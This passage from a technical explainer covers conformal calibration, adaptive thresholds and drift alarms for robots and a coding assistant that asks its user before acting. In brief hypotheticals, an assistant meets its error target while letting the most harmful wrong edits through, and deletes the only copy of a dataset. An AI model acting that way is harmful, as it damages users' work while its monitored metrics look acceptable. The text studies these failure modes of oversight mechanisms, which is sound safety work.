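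So if at least 90% of old runs have a score no higher than q, at least 90% of new runs have a score no higher than q + M. This argument doesn't use likelihood ratios, and it holds even if the new policy takes actions that never appear in the log. As with other calibration on whole episodes, the errors within a run can depend on one another. Cherenson and Panagou use this approach to calibrate teams of robots, with a score that can allow, for example, one robot in five to exceed its error limit.

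### How to find M

M comes from a bound on how quickly two runs can separate. Suppose the new policy changes each control input by at most u. Suppose also that any existing difference between the runs grows by at most a factor L at each step, while the changed input adds at most u. After T steps, the difference is at most

u × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

For 50 steps, the sum is about 10 if L = 0.9, 50 if L = 1 and 1,164 if L = 1.1. The robot papers derive a similar constant from the smoothness of the robot, its environment and its controller, then multiply it by the largest change in the control input to get M. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that this constant grows exponentially with the length of the run and can be too conservative for long runs.

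Engineers can't calculate M until they know the new policy, which depends on the new margin. An earlier paper, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), solves this with a constant κ, the most that the score can change when the margin changes by one unit. The new margin must then satisfy

new r ≥ q + κ × |new r − old r|.

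If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ) when q is below the old margin r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) otherwise. With r = 2, κ = 0.3 and a measured q of 1, the margin falls to 1.23 rather than to 1, because the engineers can't yet be sure that 1 will still be enough under the new policy. If q is 2.5, the margin rises to 2.71.

Repeated updates are meant to reach a stable margin, one that equals the quantile of the errors it produces. Ignoring sampling error, each update multiplies the distance from this stable margin by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), so convergence is certain if κ is below one third. Each new margin meets its target with a chosen confidence whether or not the margins converge, so there is no unprotected period during refitting.

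### Results in simulation

In the 2026 paper, a simulated robot crosses a maze with 17 round obstacles. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set κ to 0.3 and did 200 calibration runs before each of 20 updates. They aimed to keep the model error within the margin in 90% of runs.

| Method | Runs with model error within the margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate each time, no allowance for the shift | 87.2% | 100% |
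| Recalibrate with M | 99.8% | 100% |

The shift is larger than it appears from the second row. To be 95% confident of a 90% target with 200 runs, their formula sets q at the third-highest score. That should have kept coverage well above 90%, but without M it still fell below 90%. However, all three methods avoided every obstacle, so the maze results aren't evidence that the extra margin prevents collisions. Calibrating once worked well for an inverted pendulum.

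Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2025) simulated a car near a pedestrian who moves away from it. The planner's margin and cost settled after a few updates, and its coverage and safety targets held throughout. However, κ was sometimes above 1, where the theory no longer applies. They also estimated κ from small changes to the policy and treated it as a setting to tune, so the result supports the method in practice but not its guarantee.

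### Two costs in caution

Capping the likelihood ratio keeps an agent close to its old behaviour, even where a large change would be harmless. This is because the ratio depends on how much the probabilities of actions change, regardless of what the actions do. If the new assistant just prefers other variable names, its ratios can be enormous even though its edits work equally well. But the method needs only a bounded loss, and it works even in an environment where one small change has drastic effects.

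A margin allows harmless changes of this kind as long as they barely move the score, but it must be large when small changes can have large effects. If differences between two runs fade, as with L = 0.9, M stays below ten times the change in input however long the run is, which helps the margin. The product of likelihood ratios can still keep growing, so this recovery does not help the cap.

The coding assistant's developers could try the second route with the session score described earlier, the lowest uncertainty score among a session's wrong proposals, and lower the threshold by M. But one different word in a language model's context can lead to a different edit, whereas the controllers in the robot papers change gradually with their margins. Unless the developers can rule out a jump across the score's whole range, M equals that range and the assistant must ask about everything. To justify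 a smaller M, they would have to measure real sessions, and that M would fail if a later session were more sensitive than the ones measured.

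## Does recalibrating during deployment restore a guarantee?

A margin that developers set in advance has to cover the most sensitive session that could occur. Developers could instead keep adjusting the threshold while the assistant works, tightening it after mistakes and loosening it when there are few. Some methods never stop adjusting, unlike the warm-up run that Piatrashyn and colleagues propose. These methods can guarantee an average error rate without assuming exchangeability, however strongly the agent's actions affect its later states. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average, and the methods need feedback that many assistants don't get.

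### The update and its bound

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed tolerance α in the conformal calculation with a level αₜ that changes after every round:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. The coding assistant's developers could apply this to the miss rate by treating each wrong proposal as one round. The assistant sets its threshold from the logged scores for a tolerance of αₜ, and eₜ is 1 if it acts on the wrong proposal and 0 if it asks. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and a catch raises it by 0.001, so nine catches offset one miss.

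Adding up T updates gives the final level:

final level = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses)

Rearranging this gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − final level) / (γT).

The level can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the assistant asks about everything, so it can't miss a wrong proposal and the level rises. Above 1, it acts on everything, so every wrong proposal is a miss and the level falls. Each update moves the level by less than γ, which keeps it between −γ and 1 + γ. The gap between the average miss rate and α is therefore at most

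(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If α₁ is 0.1 and γ is 0.01, this bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 0.91 after 10,000. Most of its width is needed only for miss rates below the target, when the agent is too cautious. Since the final level is at least −γ, the miss rate can exceed its target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), or 1.1 points after 1,000 rounds. If one proposal in ten is wrong, 1,000 rounds take 10,000 steps, or 200 sessions of 50 steps each.

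The derivation only adds up what happened in one run, so it holds regardless of where each proposal came from. It still applies if the previous threshold led the user to rewrite a file, or let the assistant damage one, and the next proposal is unlike anything in the log. The proof requires only that asking about everything prevents misses, that acting on everything allows them all, and that the developers learn the result of every round.

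A larger step size γ makes the bound tighter but the threshold less stable. Starting from a level of 10%, the assistant could miss 12 wrong proposals in a row before it began to ask about everything. With γ = 0.1 it could miss only two, but it would then keep asking about everything until it had caught at least eight wrong proposals. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 to predict stock volatility, with a target coverage of 90%. On four stocks where a fixed level clearly failed, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance. Stock prices didn't respond to the prediction intervals, so the test doesn't show how the update behaves when its own decisions change the data.

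Offline calibration still gives a useful starting point. In a simplified case with one constant best level, Gibbs and Candès show that the distance between the starting level and the best one replaces max(α₁, 1 − α₁) in the bound. If the best level is 5% and the developers start at 10%, the expected gap after 1,000 rounds is at most half a percentage point.

### What an average leaves out

The 10% of wrong proposals that get through may be the most harmful 10%. If one wrong proposal in ten would delete data, the assistant could let all of those through, catch the rest and still meet its target exactly. The update counts every miss equally and doesn't steer the assistant away from states where misses cluster.

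The update also reacts only after the damage, so it can't restore the files. A 50-step session with five wrong proposals is too short for it to help much. Five misses in a row would lower the level from 10% to 5.5%, which would make the next session slightly safer.

The bound also doesn't compare the threshold with any other rule. The assistant could meet its target by constantly asking questions in off-track states that a different rule would have avoided. The developers would see the same miss rate under either rule, even though the user would have answered far more questions with this threshold.

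*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives results for shorter periods. The 2021 paper had a similar short-term result, but it assumed that the size of the shift was known, that the data came from a hidden Markov model (a process driven by an unobserved state) and that nobody refitted the predictor. The 2022 paper drops all three assumptions but still needs a reasonably smooth score distribution. A short-term bound can limit long spells of misses, but those misses can still fall on the most harmful actions.

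Even the long-run average depends on letting the rule become as cautious as necessary. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the update in a robot's safety filter. At each step, the filter compares the state that a learned model predicted with the one inferred from the cameras, and uses the errors so far to set a radius around the next prediction. It then searches within this radius for the most dangerous state, and a backup policy takes over if that state is too dangerous. In tests on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin, with camera images arriving ten steps late, the filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing filter. The tests replayed recorded runs, so they didn't cover a full session after an intervention.

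Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large radius would include impossible states and make the robot too cautious. With the cap, the guarantee requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and they acknowledge that the filter's own recovery actions can violate this. A developer who allowed the assistant at most five questions per session would lose the assumption-free bound in the same way. The robot's remaining guarantee is also weak. With their settings for the real arm, it allows the prediction error to exceed the radius on 56% of steps in a ten-second run, and this limit holds with only 75% probability.

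### When nobody checks the accepted actions

Like SafeDAgger, the coding assistant may get reliable feedback only when it hands over. Suppose users notice and report half of the bad edits it makes without asking, and the developers count unreported edits as good. The update would bring the recorded miss rate to 10%, but the true rate would be about 18%.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, correct for missing feedback when its probability is known. Their method, intermittent quantile tracking, adjusts a value q that sets the width of a prediction interval, so a larger q means more caution. If feedback arrives, the update is

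new q = q + (γ/p)(e − α),

where p was the probability of getting feedback at that step and e is 1 if the interval missed the right answer. Otherwise, q stays the same. If a reviewer checks a random fifth of the steps, each check counts five times, and the average movement of q is the same as if the reviewer had checked them all.

With a constant step size γ and a constant probability p that the reviewer checks a step, their bound on the gap between the average error and the target α is (B + γ/p)/(γT), where B is the highest possible score and T is the number of steps. For B = 1 and γ = 0.01, the bound after 1,000 steps is 10.1 percentage points with full feedback and 10.5 when the reviewer checks a fifth of the steps. It can hold only on average over which steps the reviewer checks, because the threshold q doesn't respond to unchecked errors, however many there are. In a test on Amazon's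 share price, with the true price revealed 10% of the time, coverage stayed near its 90% target for small and medium values of γ. Large values led to very wide intervals.

The correction divides by p, the probability that an action is checked, so it fails if p is zero for some actions. An assistant that learns only from answers to its questions has p = 0 whenever it acts without asking. Developers could fix this by having someone review a random tenth of accepted edits. User complaints are a poor substitute, since the chance of a complaint depends on whether the edit was wrong.

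Zhao and colleagues built this update into ConformalDAgger, a version of DAgger. The robot asks the expert for help when its interval is too wide, and the expert also intervenes at random on about 20% of steps. After each round of deployment, they retrain the robot on the expert's actions.

In simulation, a robot moved a cup to a place the expert preferred, and the expert changed that preference in one round. With ConformalDAgger, the share of steps with expert help rose from about 20% to 60% in that round, while it stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help partly based on disagreement between networks. ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action at most 40% of the time after the change and about 20% later, compared with up to 100% and later about 40% for EnsembleDAgger. In a test with a real robot arm wiping a line off a whiteboard, the expert switched from straight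 strokes to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger then asked for much more help, and its retrained policy produced a clearer zigzag.

These tests changed which action was correct, not which states the robot reached. In one simulated test, the experimenters did move the robot's starting position, and ConformalDAgger performed about as well as EnsembleDAgger, but that shift didn't come from the robot's own mistakes. The intervals also reset at the start of each episode, which lasted at most 100 steps in simulation, so a long-run guarantee had little time to take effect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robots usually work over such finite periods.

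### Learning a threshold from thumbs up or down

A question-answering system has the opposite gap in its feedback. A user can rate an answer, but if the system replies "I don't know", nobody learns whether its answer would have been right. This is "bandit" feedback, which means that the learner sees the result only of the option it chose. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, use such feedback to set a threshold and aim to control selective risk, which the earlier update doesn't bound.

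Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a probability for each of, say, 1,000 possible thresholds and draws one at random for each question.
2. The system answers if its confidence is at least the threshold, and otherwise abstains.
3. The user rates any answer as right or wrong.
4. The algorithm calculates a loss that penalises abstentions and, much more heavily, wrong answers.
5. It raises the probability of thresholds with low losses and lowers that of the others.

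One rating provides information about many thresholds. If the system answers with a confidence of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have produced the same answer and rating. If it abstains at that confidence, every threshold above 0.7 would have made it abstain. The algorithm updates the whole group, weighting the update to correct for the chance of drawing a threshold from that group. Lee and colleagues prove that the algorithm therefore learns at a rate comparable to that of a system that sees the correct answer every time.

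The guarantee holds even if the user chooses each question after seeing the system's earlier replies. With high probability, the selective risk exceeds its target by at most an amount roughly proportional to 1/√T, provided the system keeps answering a reasonable share of questions. The bound is loose in practice. With 1,000 thresholds and 60,000 questions, half of them answered, selective risk could still be about 10 percentage points above its target at 90% confidence.

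In tests of that length, Lee and colleagues mixed an easier and a harder set of trivia questions and set a 10% target. With GPT-5.4 answering, selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions were hard and 13.8% when four fifths were. Across the mixtures and models, the error rate was about 5% to 7% on the easier set and 16% to 21% on the harder one. A user who asks mainly hard questions would therefore see an error rate well above the target, even if the overall average met it.

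Two simulations let the system's behaviour affect later questions. In one, a language model saw the system's past decisions and tried to choose questions that would make it fail. It began with hard questions, which made the system abstain more, and then mixed in easier ones. Selective risk stayed below its 20% target. In the other, a simulated user held conversations of up to ten turns about a passage of text. Selective risk fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, near the 10% target, compared with 19% without abstention. This is some of the most direct evidence that an online threshold can control risk when users react to the system, but language models supplied both the questions and the ratings. In a check on the trivia questions, the ratings agreed with human ones about 92% of the time, so the measured risk could be wrong by a sizeable amount relative to a 10% target.

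The proof compares the chosen thresholds with the best fixed one on the questions that arrived. It leaves out the other questions the user could have asked under a different threshold. This omission matters more for an agent than for a system answering trivia questions, because a wrong edit can damage the project for the rest of the session.

### Controlling losses instead of prediction errors

Prediction errors are not all relevant to a decision. A robot may badly mispredict where a distant pedestrian will walk without any risk of a collision. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore apply the update to the loss from the agent's decisions. A control variable λ sets how bold the agent is, and after each step

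new λ = λ + η(ε − loss),

where ε is the tolerated average loss, η is the step size and the loss lies between 0 and 1. For the coding assistant, λ could be the deferral threshold itself, with a loss of 1 at any step where the project is broken.

Some setting must eventually be safe. More precisely, there must be a value λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than ε, whatever else happens. Then, after t steps,

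average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The assistant's safe setting is to ask about everything, but this may not stop losses at once. Suppose ε is 5% and the user needs two steps to repair a broken project after taking over. Two steps are 5% of 40, so K must be at least 40. If λ starts 0.2 above the safe value and η is 0.01, the bound after 1,000 steps is 5% + (20 + 40)/1,000, or 11%. If the assistant has deleted the only copy of a dataset and every later step fails, no K is large enough, so the guarantee no longer holds.

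Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a recorded scene of people crossing a busy area. A simulated robot had to cross the area while staying, on average, at least two metres from the nearest person. With the three larger step sizes, it crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A planner that used adaptive conformal inference to predict people's positions took about 25 to 27 seconds and collided with someone at every step size.

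The smallest step size shows the guarantee's limits more clearly. The robot kept an average distance of 3.3 metres, well above the target, because it was far from people most of the time, but it still collided with someone. The people in the recording also couldn't react to the robot, so its movements changed only its own position.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses an online error estimate to switch between two driving policies in a motorway simulation. One drives fast and the other is trained only to avoid collisions. A predictor estimates how close the nearest car will be three steps ahead, and the collision-avoiding policy takes over when this estimate plus a margin for recent prediction errors reaches a threshold.

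They also need an eventually safe policy, meaning that if the margin stays large for K steps, the policy's actions must lead to states where the predictor makes few enough errors. This assumption is about the closed loop, since slowing down can make other cars easier to predict. But the guarantee covers prediction errors, not collisions.

Huang and colleagues trained the policies and the predictor on driving at 20 to 30 metres per second, then allowed higher speeds. The table gives the average time before a collision, capped at 40 seconds, and the average speed.

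| Allowed speed (m/s) | Fast policy alone | Policy trained to use the margin | Switching to the careful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
| 20–40 | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
| 20–50 | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

In the middle row, switching nearly doubled the time before a collision, but the car drove about a third more slowly. The policy in the third column received the margin as an input and learned to respond to it through reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues suggest that this policy did worse because the margin was always small in training, so the policy never learned to handle a large one. A model fine-tuned on logs without off-track states could have the same weakness, even if it received a good uncertainty score.

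In another test of switching, a four-legged robot slowed down when it was likely to lose track of its position. It followed its route more accurately than a version without the margin, though its runs were usually slightly longer. Each route had only three repetitions.

### How late an alarm comes

Developers can keep the threshold fixed and test whether it is out of date. Checking a log every day with an ordinary statistical test would eventually give a false alarm by chance. A conformal test martingale avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. It ranks each new score among the earlier ones and converts the rank to a p-value. If nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

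A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the p-values will be unusually low or high. A bet on low values can multiply the money by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, the bettor can't expect to gain, and the probability that the money ever reaches c units is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the test runs.

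An ordinary test of this kind would also react to harmless changes in the mix of cases. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights the earlier scores by density ratios, so the test can adapt to a mild covariate shift and raise an alarm when the weights no longer explain the new scores. A second test checks only the inputs. If they have changed too, the cause of the alarm may be a covariate shift too extreme to correct. If they haven't, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. The guarantee on false alarms depends on correct weights and on a technical condition that earlier versions of the paper omitted.

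If the coding assistant's developers leave the session's history out of the inputs, this diagnosis could lead them to attribute a shift to the environment when the assistant caused it, as with the log that recorded only scores.

The bound on false alarms doesn't limit how long a true alarm takes. Each bet multiplies the total by at most 1.5, so reaching 100 units takes at least 12 bets, even under the most extreme shift. Steps within a session also depend on each other, which can trigger an alarm when nothing has changed. Using one score per session would reduce this problem, but an alarm would then take at least 12 sessions.

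Betting directly on mistakes can also take time. In the first version of the two-state example, the share of accepted edits that are wrong rises from 2.9% to 9.3%. A bettor who knew both figures could multiply the money by 3.2 after each wrong edit and by 0.93 after each right one. If outcomes were independent, the bettor would need about 100 accepted edits, about nine of them wrong, to reach 100 units and raise the alarm. If reviewers checked only a random tenth of accepted edits, the alarm would come after about 1,000 accepted edits, more than 90 of them wrong.

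The choice of signal also affects which shifts developers notice. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) monitor language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news article. They set their alarms to go off in at most 5% of streams without a shift. A test of how often the model predicted each option detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class frequency that tests based on confidence and internal representations missed. After an alarm, the system uses the stricter of two thresholds calibrated on ordinary and shifted data. However, choosing the threshold according to detected drift changed the results little, and better uncertainty scores and calibration data mattered more.

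### The price of asking about everything

After an alarm, the safest response is often to ask about every action. The coding assistant's user would then answer 50 questions in a 50-step session instead of about three, and the assistant might do little more than suggest actions. In the pedestrian test by Lekeufack and colleagues, the planner that always used the most cautious setting kept clear of people but never reached its goal.

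Full deferral can also restart the refitting cycle from the two-state example. No wrong edits get through during full deferral, so the old rule would look safe on data from that period. If the developers restored it, the alarm would eventually sound again. To avoid this, they would have to loosen the rule in small steps, as Li and colleagues do.
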